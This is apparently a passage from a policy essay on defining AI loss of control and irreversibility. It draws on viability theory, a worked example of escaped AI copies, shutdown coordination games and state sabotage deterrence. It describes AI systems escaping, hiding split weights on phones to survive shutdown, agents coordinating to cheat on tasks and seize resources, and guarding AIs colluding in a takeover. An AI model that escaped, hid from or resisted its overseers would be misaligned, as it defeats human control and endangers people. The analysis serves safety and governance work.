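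Another problem, which no threshold of harm can fix, is that companies sometimes give up control of a model on purpose. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download and change them, and the developer can no longer shut down every copy. If "humans" in the Code meant the developer alone, every such release would be a loss of control, even if each user had complete control over their own copy. Casper and Mindermann consider these releases dangerous, partly because nobody can take them back. But that danger comes from spreading control too widely, and it calls for different measures than a system that resists the people running it.

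The opposite mistake is more serious. In the human seizure, the developer might be working for the leader, and every system would do as it was told. A definition based only on control by the developer, user or operator would not count this as a loss of control. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly makes up for this by counting a significant erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident, separate from loss of control.

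### The case for waiting until no one is in control

People who want to know whether humanity has lost have good reason to prefer the stricter definitions. If a government can still shut down an AI system without excessive harm or expense, the system has not taken over, whatever has happened to the company that made it. Bengio and colleagues' definition reserves "loss of control" for events that might be final, or nearly so, and excludes incidents that only embarrass a company.

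An event meets this strict definition only once regaining control is already extremely costly or impossible. A law that required action only at that point would apply when it was hardest to obey. In the case of costly recovery, the best time to act was when the company found the first escaped copy and could still delete it. The definition did not yet apply then, because nobody could have said that the AI system was outside anyone's control.

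It would also be difficult to tell when the definition applied. Investigators can show that one company has lost control by looking at its records and asking its engineers. To show that everyone has, they would need to know what every government, cloud provider and chip manufacturer could do, including governments that keep their abilities secret. They would also have to decide whether a system is outside anyone's control if many parties, such as governments, could stop it only by acting together, and the answer is not obvious. The 2026 wording helps a little because it covers the cost of regaining control as well as who has it, but someone still has to decide whether failed diplomacy counts as a cost.

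For these reasons, a developer's loss of control and humanity's loss need separate definitions. Authorities need to hear about a developer's loss of control long before they can tell whether it will lead to anything worse. But they should not treat it as evidence that humanity has lost, because it usually won't be. Casper and Mindermann come close to this division by reserving "loss of control" for cases with no clear path back, while urging researchers to measure the abilities that could lead there and to agree on red lines in advance.

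That still leaves out the victims. A company under attack may notice it before the developer realises that its own agents are responsible. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But the office only has to accept reports of critical safety incidents, and a company that has just discovered a break-in may not know that an AI system was behind it.

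## When a loss of control is irreversible

Officials who hear that a loss of control is irreversible need to know what prevents recovery. Engineers may have no way to stop the AI systems, or they may have one that costs more than any government will pay. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers both cases, since it requires only that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. People also use "irreversible" for two other situations, so the word has at least four meanings.

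### Four meanings of "irreversible"

- Recovery may be physically impossible, so that nothing anyone could do would restore control. Human extinction is the clearest example.
- Recovery may be too unlikely. Some plan could work, such as a raid on a well-defended data centre, but it would almost certainly fail.
- Recovery may be too costly. A plan would work, but people would be right to prefer living with the loss. Cutting off a continent's electricity for a year might be such a plan.
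- Recovery may be possible at a bearable price, but nobody will ever choose it. A ministry could take its budget back from an AI system within a month, for example, but every future minister will find the system too convenient to give up.

Whether recovery would do too much harm to be worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Suppose that shutting down the world's networks would kill 100 million people because food and medicine would stop arriving. If leaving the AI systems alone carried a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and the shutdown would look worse. At 2 percent, the expected toll would be 160 million, and the shutdown would look worthwhile. New evidence about the danger could therefore reverse the judgement even if the AI systems and the networks stayed the same.

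Forecasters can predict whether people will ever choose recovery, but the people choosing can't settle the question by predicting their own choice. A forecaster might correctly predict that a government will never order a shutdown, but its ministers can't give this as a reason for not ordering one, because it is true only if they decide not to.

### States with no way back

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, gives an exact meaning to "no way back". It deals with systems that change over time and that someone can influence, though often only slightly. A state describes the whole system at one moment, and a strategy settles what to do at each moment. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, set out the theory's two main concepts:

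- The viability kernel of a set of states A, written Viab(A), contains every state from which some strategy keeps the system inside A forever.
- The capture basin of a set of states B, written Capt(B), contains every state from which some strategy brings the system into B in a finite time.

Let A be the set of acceptable states, and let its viability kernel, Viab(A), be the set of states from which people could keep the situation acceptable permanently. A state is past the point of no return if it lies outside Capt(Viab(A)), which means that no available strategy leads to the viability kernel. A simpler test is whether the state lies outside Capt(A), which means that no strategy leads back to any acceptable state. However, this test would count a state as recoverable even if people could return to A only briefly before another collapse.

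"Available" means available to whoever is acting, as in the example of the ball and the net. An actor with more ways to intervene has a larger capture basin, so it can recover from some states that would be irreversible for an actor with fewer.

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) uses these ideas to divide a system's possible states into regions. The paper is about climate and ecology rather than AI. It compares humanity to people in a boat who can row against a slow current but not up a waterfall. Part of the river is sunny, which stands for acceptable conditions, and the rest is dark. The "manageable region" is made up of the sunny places where the boat can stay in the sun forever, rowing if necessary. It is roughly the viability kernel of the sunny part. The table describes four of the regions and adds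 an invented AI example for each.

| Region | What the people in the boat can do | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in the sun forever without rowing | Every copy of a dangerous system is gone |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun forever, but only by rowing again and again, and never reach a shelter | Some copies survive, but constant policing keeps them harmless |
| Abyss | Nothing that would keep them from ending up in the dark for good, though they may be in the sun now | The copies have done no harm yet, but are already spreading too fast for anyone to stop |
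| Trench | Never reach the sun again | Human extinction |

The abyss formalizes Kokotajlo's claim that people can lose while everything still looks fine. A boat in the sunny part of an abyss is in an acceptable state, but its passengers cannot save themselves by rowing.

An irreversible change need not be a defeat. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and control nature down to the smallest detail. They can never again leave it to run itself, but they can keep conditions acceptable for as long as they keep working at it. Similarly, if the world could never again do without people who hunt for rogue AI systems, it would have lost something permanently, much as it did when it came to need people who guard nuclear weapons, but life could still be acceptable.

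### How certain must a way back be?

In the simplest version of the theory, a strategy either works or fails, but real plans only have some probability of working. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on machines that learn by trial and error, defines the viability kernel as the states from which failure can be avoided "almost surely", meaning with a probability of 1. That standard suits a robot that must not fall over, but it is far too strict for deciding whether humanity has lost, because a state would lie outside the kernel if even the best strategy left a one in a million chance of disaster.

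An obvious remedy is to pick a lower probability as the threshold and call a state past return when no strategy has at least that chance of success. Suppose the best plan for regaining control has a 30 percent chance of working. The point of no return has then passed under a 50 percent threshold but not under a 5 percent one. Two people could agree on every fact and still choose different thresholds, and mathematics can't settle which to use. A low threshold makes more sense for deciding whether to keep trying, since few people would give up on humanity at 30 percent.

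The same work also separates dangerous situations from dangerous actions. It calls an action critical if failure could still be avoided before the action but not after it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) bases its account of safety on a similar idea. It argues that people should keep authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources, and the ability of AI systems to expand themselves, and that safety doesn't require eliminating error permanently. This is sensible when people can recognize a decision as irreversible, as with a missile launch, but it helps less when the critical step seems ordinary, such as waiting another week.

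### A worked example with escaped copies

Suppose escaped copies of an AI system double in number every week, and engineers can remove R of them each week. If there are n copies this week, there will be 2n − R next week, or none if 2n − R is negative. The number holds steady when 2n − R = n, which happens when n = R. The copies multiply if their number is above this threshold and die out if it is below.

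If R = 1,000 and the company starts with 900 copies to delete, the number falls to 800, 600, 200 and then zero over the following weeks. If it starts with 1,100, the number rises to 1,200, 1,400, 1,800 and keeps growing without limit. On the first day, the two situations would look much alike to an engineer, who would be deleting the same number of copies in both, but this company can recover only from the first.

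Now suppose that other states join in and raise R to 2,000. The 1,100 copies fall to 200 within a week and to zero a week later. The threshold has risen from 1,000 to 2,000 because more people are helping, even though the AI system is the same. But the help has to arrive in time. The table shows what happens if the company continues alone, starting from 1,100 copies, and whether a larger effort that began in a given week would still succeed. The figure of 5,000 represents the most that all the world's governments could remove together.

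| Week | Copies | Would 2,000 removals a week be enough? | Would 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2,600 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 4,200 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 7,400 | No | No |

The company was past its point of no return from the start. The smaller group of states passes its own between weeks 3 and 4, and the world as a whole between weeks 5 and 6. In the meantime the price of recovery keeps rising, since the effort needed each week must always exceed the number of copies. Recovery that was cheap becomes costly, and recovery that was costly becomes impossible. (The example treats all the helpers as a single controller with one pooled figure, and leaves aside whether states would in fact cooperate.)

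The threshold is also far below the number of copies at which anyone gets hurt. Suppose the copies do no damage until there are more than 10,000 of them. With R = 1,000, any number above 5,500 is too many, because it will exceed 10,000 a week later. Any number above 3,250 is also too many, because it will exceed 5,500 a week later. Repeating the step gives limits of 2,125, about 1,563 and about 1,281, which approach 1,000. Someone who looked only one week ahead would put the point of no return at 5,500 copies instead of 1,000.

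*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in software that steers machines. Once a check finds a failure, the method has to work out how many steps earlier an intervention was needed. It can start with only the failures themselves listed as losing states. The paper also notes that the viability kernel corresponds to the "winning region" of a game, the positions from which a player can always stay safe. The game comparison suits AI systems better than the boat does, because an AI system, unlike a river, can respond to the people trying to control it. For example, copies that learned to hide would lower R, possibly just when the engineers thought they were winning.

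At exactly 1,000 copies, the engineers can hold the number steady forever by removing 1,000 a week. But a single undetected copy, or one week without removals, would make the number grow beyond their control. Heitzig and colleagues count a region as safe only if tiny disturbances can't push the system out of it, so by their standard 1,000 copies is already too many.

Measurement error narrows the margin further. An engineer who counts 950 copies will expect them to die out, but if another 100 are hidden, the true figure is 1,050 and they will multiply. Even in models where every rule is known, unsafe states can be classed as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that this can happen with the usual numerical methods for computing a viability kernel, which divide the possible states into a grid. Nobody knows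 the rules for the spread of a real AI system that precisely, so a sensible government would act well before the number of copies reached its best estimate of the threshold.

### Grading losses of control by cost

Stix and colleagues tried to find out to what extent the scenarios people worry about can be reversed. They arrived at the three grades described earlier, which range from a mild deviation to a strict, permanent loss of control.

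Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a bad outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost, using either published figures for a similar disaster or their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

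Stix and colleagues then plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence. They set the upper limit for deviations at a threshold the U.S. government had used for cyberattacks of national importance, about 1.4 billion dollars after inflation. The top of the scale is 550 trillion dollars. Even the lowest-cost scenario, at about 30 billion dollars, is above the threshold, so none of the 12 counts as a deviation. This is unsurprising, because few people write detailed scenarios about minor incidents.

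The graph shows little about reversibility, however, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. They explain that the scenarios rarely include details about how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and that longer disasters tend to cost more. But using one number for both axes puts every point on a single diagonal line, so a disaster that people could stop within a day would look the same as an equally expensive one that they could never stop.

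The study excludes disempowerment, so its graph leaves out the benign takeover, even though that takeover is completely irreversible. People in that case are healthy and safe, so it might score near zero for severity and at the top for persistence. The graph can't show that combination because both scores come from the same number.

### Preparing before control is lost

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two cases in Bengio and colleagues' definition. He argues that governments need a plan for regaining control where that would be "extremely costly", but that only prevention helps where it would be "impossible". He adds that the impossible cases would all last indefinitely but need not end in extinction, since some would leave humanity marginalised instead.

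He further divides the extremely costly cases by whether an AI system is working against people. In an adversarial case, a rogue system anticipates what people will do, so governments should respond with increasingly forceful measures and keep each in place until they have checked that the danger is over. In an accidental case, the trouble comes from how systems interact, as when many AI agents compete for energy or money faster than anyone can follow. Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, would suit accidental cases better.

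The measures fall into three classes. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The second class includes cutting networks and shutting down groups of data centres. The most drastic would switch off power and industrial production, and would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher suggests using each class when the damage from the AI systems is about as large as the damage the measures would do.

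An AI system may still exist after it has been contained. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces once governments relax. Governments would have to either eliminate the threat before restoring the networks or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. In Heitzig and colleagues' terms, indefinite restrictions would be a backwater, since people would be safe only as long as they maintained the restrictions.

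His most important claim is that preparation can make regaining control extremely costly in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control. Large power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody could bypass through a computer network. With both safeguards in place, an AI system that had seized every robot and power station would still depend on people.

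A different kind of preparation would make the response less harmful. If countries had stores of food and medicine and could run essential services without the internet, shutting down the networks would kill fewer people. Gruetzemacher expects that leaders would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown. In the earlier calculation, reducing the deaths from a shutdown from 100 million to 10 million would make the shutdown worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were only 1 percent. This preparation would help in cases where recovery is possible but too harmful, and perhaps also where leaders would otherwise never choose it.

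*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents in finance. If the harm is reversible, people can keep it within limits by monitoring the agents as they run, provided that they can see violations and react quickly enough, among other conditions. The paper offers a proof that this kind of control can't keep irreversible harm within limits, so safeguards have to be in place before the agents start.

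Gruetzemacher's claim is persuasive for any single weakness but much harder to believe for all of them together. He says someone would need an exhaustive list of the conditions under which recovery stays possible, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage such a project. One missing item might be enough for a capable system to prevent recovery. His examples also assume that defences that are secure today would hold against a superintelligent attacker. He acknowledges that he has left out how people would detect and verify a loss of control, and that many of the measures might have little effect unless they were adopted worldwide. The omission of detection matters a great deal for the most drastic measures, because he thinks they would require very high confidence that the danger was real, and in the copies example the world had only about five weeks to act.

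He also hopes that good preparation would deter AI systems from trying to take over by making them less sure of success. But he notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks, and would be hard to deter because it has nothing to lose.

### When people can't stop AI systems, and when they don't want to

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about how governments might prevent superintelligence, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people will not want to turn them off, for instance because the economy, the armed forces or people's love lives have become too entangled with them. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

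Nobody knows how close the hard point is. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) reported that no single button can shut AI off. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run on many machines at once. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The hard point could therefore pass unnoticed, because the only sure way to find out whether it has passed is to try to shut down a system that is resisting.

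One reader of Alfour's essay thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another mentioned GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew and then brought back for paying customers because people liked it. The reversal is weak evidence, because it shows only that a company will give in to its customers over one product, and OpenAI could have refused.

The best objection to the soft point is that political will comes and goes. Alfour had also described the soft point as the time when too little geopolitical will remains to turn the systems off. A reader replied that this will might be absent now, return in a few years and then vanish again, and asked how something that fluctuates can have a point of no return. The reader suggested, for example, that mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, or that China's leader might decide superintelligence had to be stopped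 and threaten war over it.

Alfour accepted that he had expressed himself badly. He meant a situation in which everything is so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left anymore", not that nobody currently wants to regulate AI.

This reply preserves the idea of a soft point of no return but makes that point much harder to reach. A government that is too fond of its AI systems to switch them off has passed it under the original wording, but not under the revised wording if an election, a disaster or a new leader could still change its mind. The soft point now requires that people have lost the ability to form the wish to switch the systems off, perhaps because AI systems shape what every official reads, or because anyone who wanted a shutdown could never win office. That would be a real point of no return, but today's politics are far from it.

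Recent events suggest that the will to slow AI development can return, although the evidence here is a statement by one company, which is far from a government decision. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic took up the idea of a slowdown again in June 2026. Anthropic argued that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that without global coordination, companies and governments would face hard choices under competitive pressure. The Internet Governance Project is skeptical, and points out that unemployment remains low despite predictions that AI would eliminate jobs.

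Even if people are sure to regain the will to stop the AI systems, they may lose the means to do so first. In the copies example, governments could still succeed if they resolved to act in week 5, but not if they waited until week 6. A temporary lack of will can therefore cause people to pass the hard point of no return.

That is a good reason to preserve the ability to restrict AI even while the political will to use it is missing. Malo Bourgon made this argument in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that the political will to restrict the most advanced AI certainly doesn't exist yet, but countries should build the technical, legal and institutional ability to do it so that they have the option later. An off-switch would keep the current lack of will from having irreversible results, provided that AI systems couldn't disable it before it was used.

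### Whether costly recovery is a defeat

In the case of costly recovery, governments have not yet decided whether to shut down much of the internet to remove the escaped copies. Stix and colleagues would call this a bounded loss of control, and Gruetzemacher would call it extremely costly. It is physically possible to reverse, because we assume in this case that a shutdown would work.

In Heitzig and colleagues' terms, conditions are still "sunny" for most people, but they can't stay that way if the copies keep multiplying and eventually do harm. The only way to a "shelter" is through the "dark", meaning that governments would have to accept a period of terrible disruption to reach safety. The longer they wait, the harder this may become.

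Recovery might still be possible if some copies survived a shutdown. In the worked example, the shutdown would only have to bring the number of copies below what engineers could remove each week once the networks came back. This fails if the surviving copies are hidden too well for engineers to find. Governments might then need to replace a large part of the world's computers and network equipment, which Gruetzemacher says would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. That would cost much more than a few weeks offline.

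If governments have lost control of an AI system but could still stop its copies with a shutdown, the loss is not yet irreversible. They could decide for or against a shutdown, depending on how dangerous they believe the copies are. If they refuse because a shutdown would do more harm than the copies, they may be right. If they refuse only because each is waiting for another to go first, an observer might reasonably predict that they will never regain control. The loss would become irreversible once no shutdown they could still carry out would work.

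## When other actors could still stop an AI takeover

Whether governments, companies or other AI systems could still stop a takeover depends on how powerful the AI systems attempting it are, but also on whether anyone who could stop them knows how and is willing to try. For example, a shutdown that would work doesn't help if the governments that would have to carry it out never start it.

### What a decisive strategic advantage is

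The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the situation. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI system that started a war that killed everyone and destroyed its own computers would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

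In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith uses "decisive strategic advantage" slightly differently. Roughly, AI systems have this advantage if they would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if they tried. Until they have it, people are safe because the AI systems can't take over, but after that people are safe only if the AI systems choose not to. Some researchers therefore say that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because if it fails when an AI system is already this powerful, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. But well-aligned AI systems might have the advantage for centuries without using it to harm anyone.

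It may be impossible to say when AI systems first gain the advantage needed to take over. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt has some probability of success, so successive AI systems could each have a better chance than the last. A commenter on his essay asked whether a try becomes critical when the AI's chance of winning is 50, 90 or 99 percent, and pointed out that AI systems could misjudge their own chances. An overcautious AI might miss its first real opportunity and attack several versions later, so surviving the first critical try wouldn't prove that the AI was safe.

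### Four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, depending on whether AI agents need one another to take over, whether they coordinate, and how close together in time they act.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | How far people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one agent could take over without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
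| Coordination: a set of agents could take over together, and is able to coordinate | All of them try, together | Harder, but people could delay or prevent it by keeping agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation: agents that all sought power within a short period would disempower people, even without coordinating | All of them happen to seek power at about the same time | Harder still, since keeping the agents apart is not enough |
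| Long-term correlation: the same, but over a long period | All of them seek power at some time in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have time to deal with each agent |

Roughly speaking, Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they have a common origin and the same goals for the world. A thousand such copies could therefore together have a unilateral advantage. Copies that each aim only at their own survival are separate agents, and so are AI systems trained by different companies, even if their goals are similar.

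Whether a period counts as short or long depends on how quickly people can recover. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from an AI company and starts copying itself onto computers in one country. Another agent later does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if the gap is only a few days, they have to fight both at once.

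Agents could revolt at the same time without planning it, because a war or a natural disaster could improve all of their chances of success at once. One visible revolt could also set off others, because agents might hope to share in the gains or fear that people would crack down on every AI system if the revolt failed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence about how AI agents coordinate. According to The New Indian Express' *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, investigators counted around 1,200 agents in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. These agents had no decisive strategic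 advantage, since people stopped them. But the incident shows that an attempt to keep agents apart can fail, and that agents in contact don't always act together, since about 500 did not join the attack.

Paul Christiano sees a closer resemblance to a takeover. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he believes the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

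### Why holding back one AI may take other AIs

People could prevent a unilateral advantage by making sure that the rest of the world can always defeat any single AI agent. But the world may increasingly have to rely on other AI agents to do this. For example, a country might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a company might need a second AI to supervise an AI assistant whose work no human understands. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, people will likely eventually build an agent that they can hold back only with other powerful agents.

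The guarding agents might then be able to take over together with the agent they guard. Suppose that people alone could defeat any force with a strength below 100. An agent with a strength of 150 could overcome them, but not if four other agents, each with a strength of 50, took the people's side. No agent has a unilateral advantage, but all five together have a strength of 350 against the people's 100. Power is widely dispersed here, but AI systems hold most of it.

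This does not make a joint takeover inevitable. The guards may be unable to coordinate with the agent they guard, for example because people monitor every channel between them. Carlsmith also suggests that people could rely less on AI guards by using non-agentic AI tools or ordinary technology whose workings they can check, and that some kinds of defence may be much easier than attack. He still expects some set of AI agents to eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated, partly because it would be difficult to stop highly superintelligent agents from coordinating in ways humans can't understand.

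According to another comment on the essay, the first critical try need not involve a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose people irreversibly make misaligned AI systems an essential part of the world economy, a mistake they may not notice until five years later. The critical try was the decision to rely on those systems, even if people had protected themselves against an AI-led military coup. The commenter compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, when you know you will lose but can't predict how. The commenter adds that clever people often take money from others without force or obvious deception, for instance through casinos and payday loans.

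This is a good objection to treating every defeat as a violent seizure of power. It works less well against the idea of a long-term correlation advantage, because AI systems already have that kind of advantage if they are essential to the economy and would disempower people if they all sought power over several years. But the two ideas differ if people lose power without any AI system ever seeking it.

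### What a coalition can do

To say exactly what "could still stop it" means, we need a definition of what a group can do. A group can *secure* an outcome if it has a joint plan that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does. For a group G and an outcome X:

G can secure X if there is a plan for G such that, for every response by the others, X happens.

Game theorists use an effectivity function to list the outcomes each group can guarantee. Computer scientists use a related tool, alternating-time temporal logic, to describe what groups can guarantee over time. For example, it can express the claim that three governments have a strategy that guarantees that AI systems never control the power grid, or that AI systems control it only until some later date.

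The order of the words in the definition matters. Suppose an AI system can hide in either of two data centres, and a government has time to raid only one. For each hiding place, there is a raid that would work. But if the AI system can choose where to hide after it sees the government's plan, no plan is guaranteed to work. If both sides have to choose in secret, neither is guaranteed to succeed, but each has a 50 percent chance if it chooses at random. A group that can't guarantee a good outcome may therefore still have a fair chance of one.

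People who say that others "could still stop" a takeover often run together three different claims:

- The group has a plan that would work.
- The group knows which plan that is.
- The group would carry the plan out.

Suppose the AI system has already settled in one of the two data centres and can't move. Raiding that data centre would certainly work, but this plan doesn't help the government unless it knows where the AI system is. Otherwise, both data centres would look like reasonable targets. An inspector who found the right one would change what the government could achieve without giving it any new weapons.

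Carlsmith's definition of a decisive strategic advantage concerns the third claim as well as the first, because it depends on whether AI systems *would* succeed if they tried, given how people would actually respond. If three governments have a joint plan that would defeat an AI system, but distrust one another too much to use it, the AI system would succeed. It therefore has a decisive strategic advantage even though people have the power to stop it. A treaty that made the governments trust one another could remove that advantage without changing the AI.

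### A shutdown that needs three governments

The following game, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. An AI system will take over unless three governments all shut down their networks. A government that shuts down, or "joins", loses 20, whether or not the others join. Each government loses 100 if the AI takes over. The table shows one government's total loss.

| | Both other governments join | At least one other refuses |
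|---|---|---|
| It joins | 20 | 120 |
| It refuses | 100 | 100 |

The three governments can secure their safety only if all three join. If all of them join, none has a reason to back out, because backing out would raise its loss from 20 to 100. If none of them join, none has a reason to start, because joining alone would raise its loss from 100 to 120. Both situations are equilibria, which means that no government can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The governments lose 60 in total if they all join and 300 if none do.

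Whether a government should join depends on how likely it thinks the others are to join. If q is the probability that both of them join, its expected loss from joining is 20q + 120(1 − q), or 120 − 100q. Its loss from refusing is 100, so joining is better when q is more than 0.2. If each of the others joins independently with probability p, then q = p², and joining is better when p is more than the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. A government that thought each of its partners had a 40 percent chance of joining would therefore refuse, even though all three want the same outcome and none of them gains from the others' failure.

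Larger groups need much more trust. If ten governments all had to join, each would need to think each of the others at least about 84 percent likely to do so. With a hundred governments, the threshold is about 98 percent. Making a shutdown less damaging lowers the threshold. If each of three governments lost 5 instead of 20 from a shutdown, it would fall from 45 to about 22 percent, so stores of food and medicine would make cooperation easier as well as saving lives. The threshold is also lower if governments tend to make the same decision. If the other two always acted alike, as they might if both relied on the same intelligence report, a 20 percent chance that they would join would be enough.

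Governments can also shut down their networks in turn. If one government shuts down first, publicly and in a way it can't reverse, and a second follows, the last will join because it would lose 20 by joining and 100 by refusing. The second government can predict this, so it will join too, and the first can safely begin. A conditional promise works in a similar way. If each government's networks went offline only when all three had given the order, a government would lose nothing by agreeing to join if another refused. This requires technology that enforces the condition and a way to check that nobody has kept a secret network running.

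Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model the race between states to build superintelligence as a similar game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table seems to swap the scores for racing alone and holding back alone, since as printed a state would always do better to hold back. If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, as their explanation implies, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine.

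Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a newspaper column from September 2026, instead compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or perhaps to a game of chicken, in which both drive towards a crash and each hopes the other will swerve. The right game depends on what a state expects to happen if it races and the others don't. A state that is sure it can control superintelligence may think the prize is worth cheating for. Katzke and Futerman think it should expect a high risk of war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) calculates how severe the dangers have to be before pausing is in a state's own interest. The calculation accounts for the gap between the two states, because the state ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind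 is tempted to cut corners.

Even a well-informed state may choose badly for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence, because a 10 percent risk is smaller than a 20 percent risk. But if China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, the risk to humanity from waiting would be only 2 percent (10 percent of 20 percent), compared with 10 percent from building. The United States would know how to help stop a takeover and be able to do so, but would choose not to.

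Needing fewer governments does not always help either. If any two of the three could stop the AI system, each would prefer to leave the shutdown to the other two and save itself 20. The governments would probably either quarrel about who gets to stay out or all fail to shut the system down.

### Steering and vetoes

A group steers if it can ensure an outcome it has chosen, and it has a veto over an outcome if it can prevent it. In the shutdown game, each government can veto the rescue by refusing to join, but none can bring it about alone. Many actors can therefore hold vetoes over a rescue even when none of them is able to prevent the disaster.

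An actor that can veto any one of several AI projects may not be able to veto all of them together. For example, if AI systems want to build on farmland and in a city, and a government can cut power to either site but not to both, the government can block the worse project but has to accept the other.

A veto may still give people some ability to steer if they can bargain with it. For example, they could offer to leave the power on in return for clean water. Bargaining works only if the AI systems need what people can withhold, believe that people will withhold it, and can't seize it. Threatening to cut the power would achieve little against AI systems that could build their own power station within a month.

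### Whether states could block a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that powerful states already have a kind of veto over one another's most dangerous AI projects. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI, so it would threaten to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike the shutdown game, MAIM does not need everyone to cooperate, because a single capable rival can sabotage the project.

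If they are right, other actors could often stop a takeover by preventing the AI system from being built. But they could not use sabotage to decide what kind of AI eventually gets built or what it is for. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable system that they can verify.

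Critics have questioned whether states could stop a rival through sabotage. They doubt that it would work, that states would know when to use it, and that states would carry it out or frighten anyone by threatening to.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that sabotage would work now. Data centres are so large and hot that they would be hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. David Abecassis is less confident in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can restore an earlier version if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium enrichment machines, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United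 States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this never halted AI development.

His evidence better supports a veto that delays a project than one that ends it. Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja if saboteurs can keep causing it. If each attack set a project back by six months and the next took four months to prepare, a rival could hold the project back indefinitely. If preparation took eight months, the project would gain two months each time and eventually finish. Preparation will probably take longer as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

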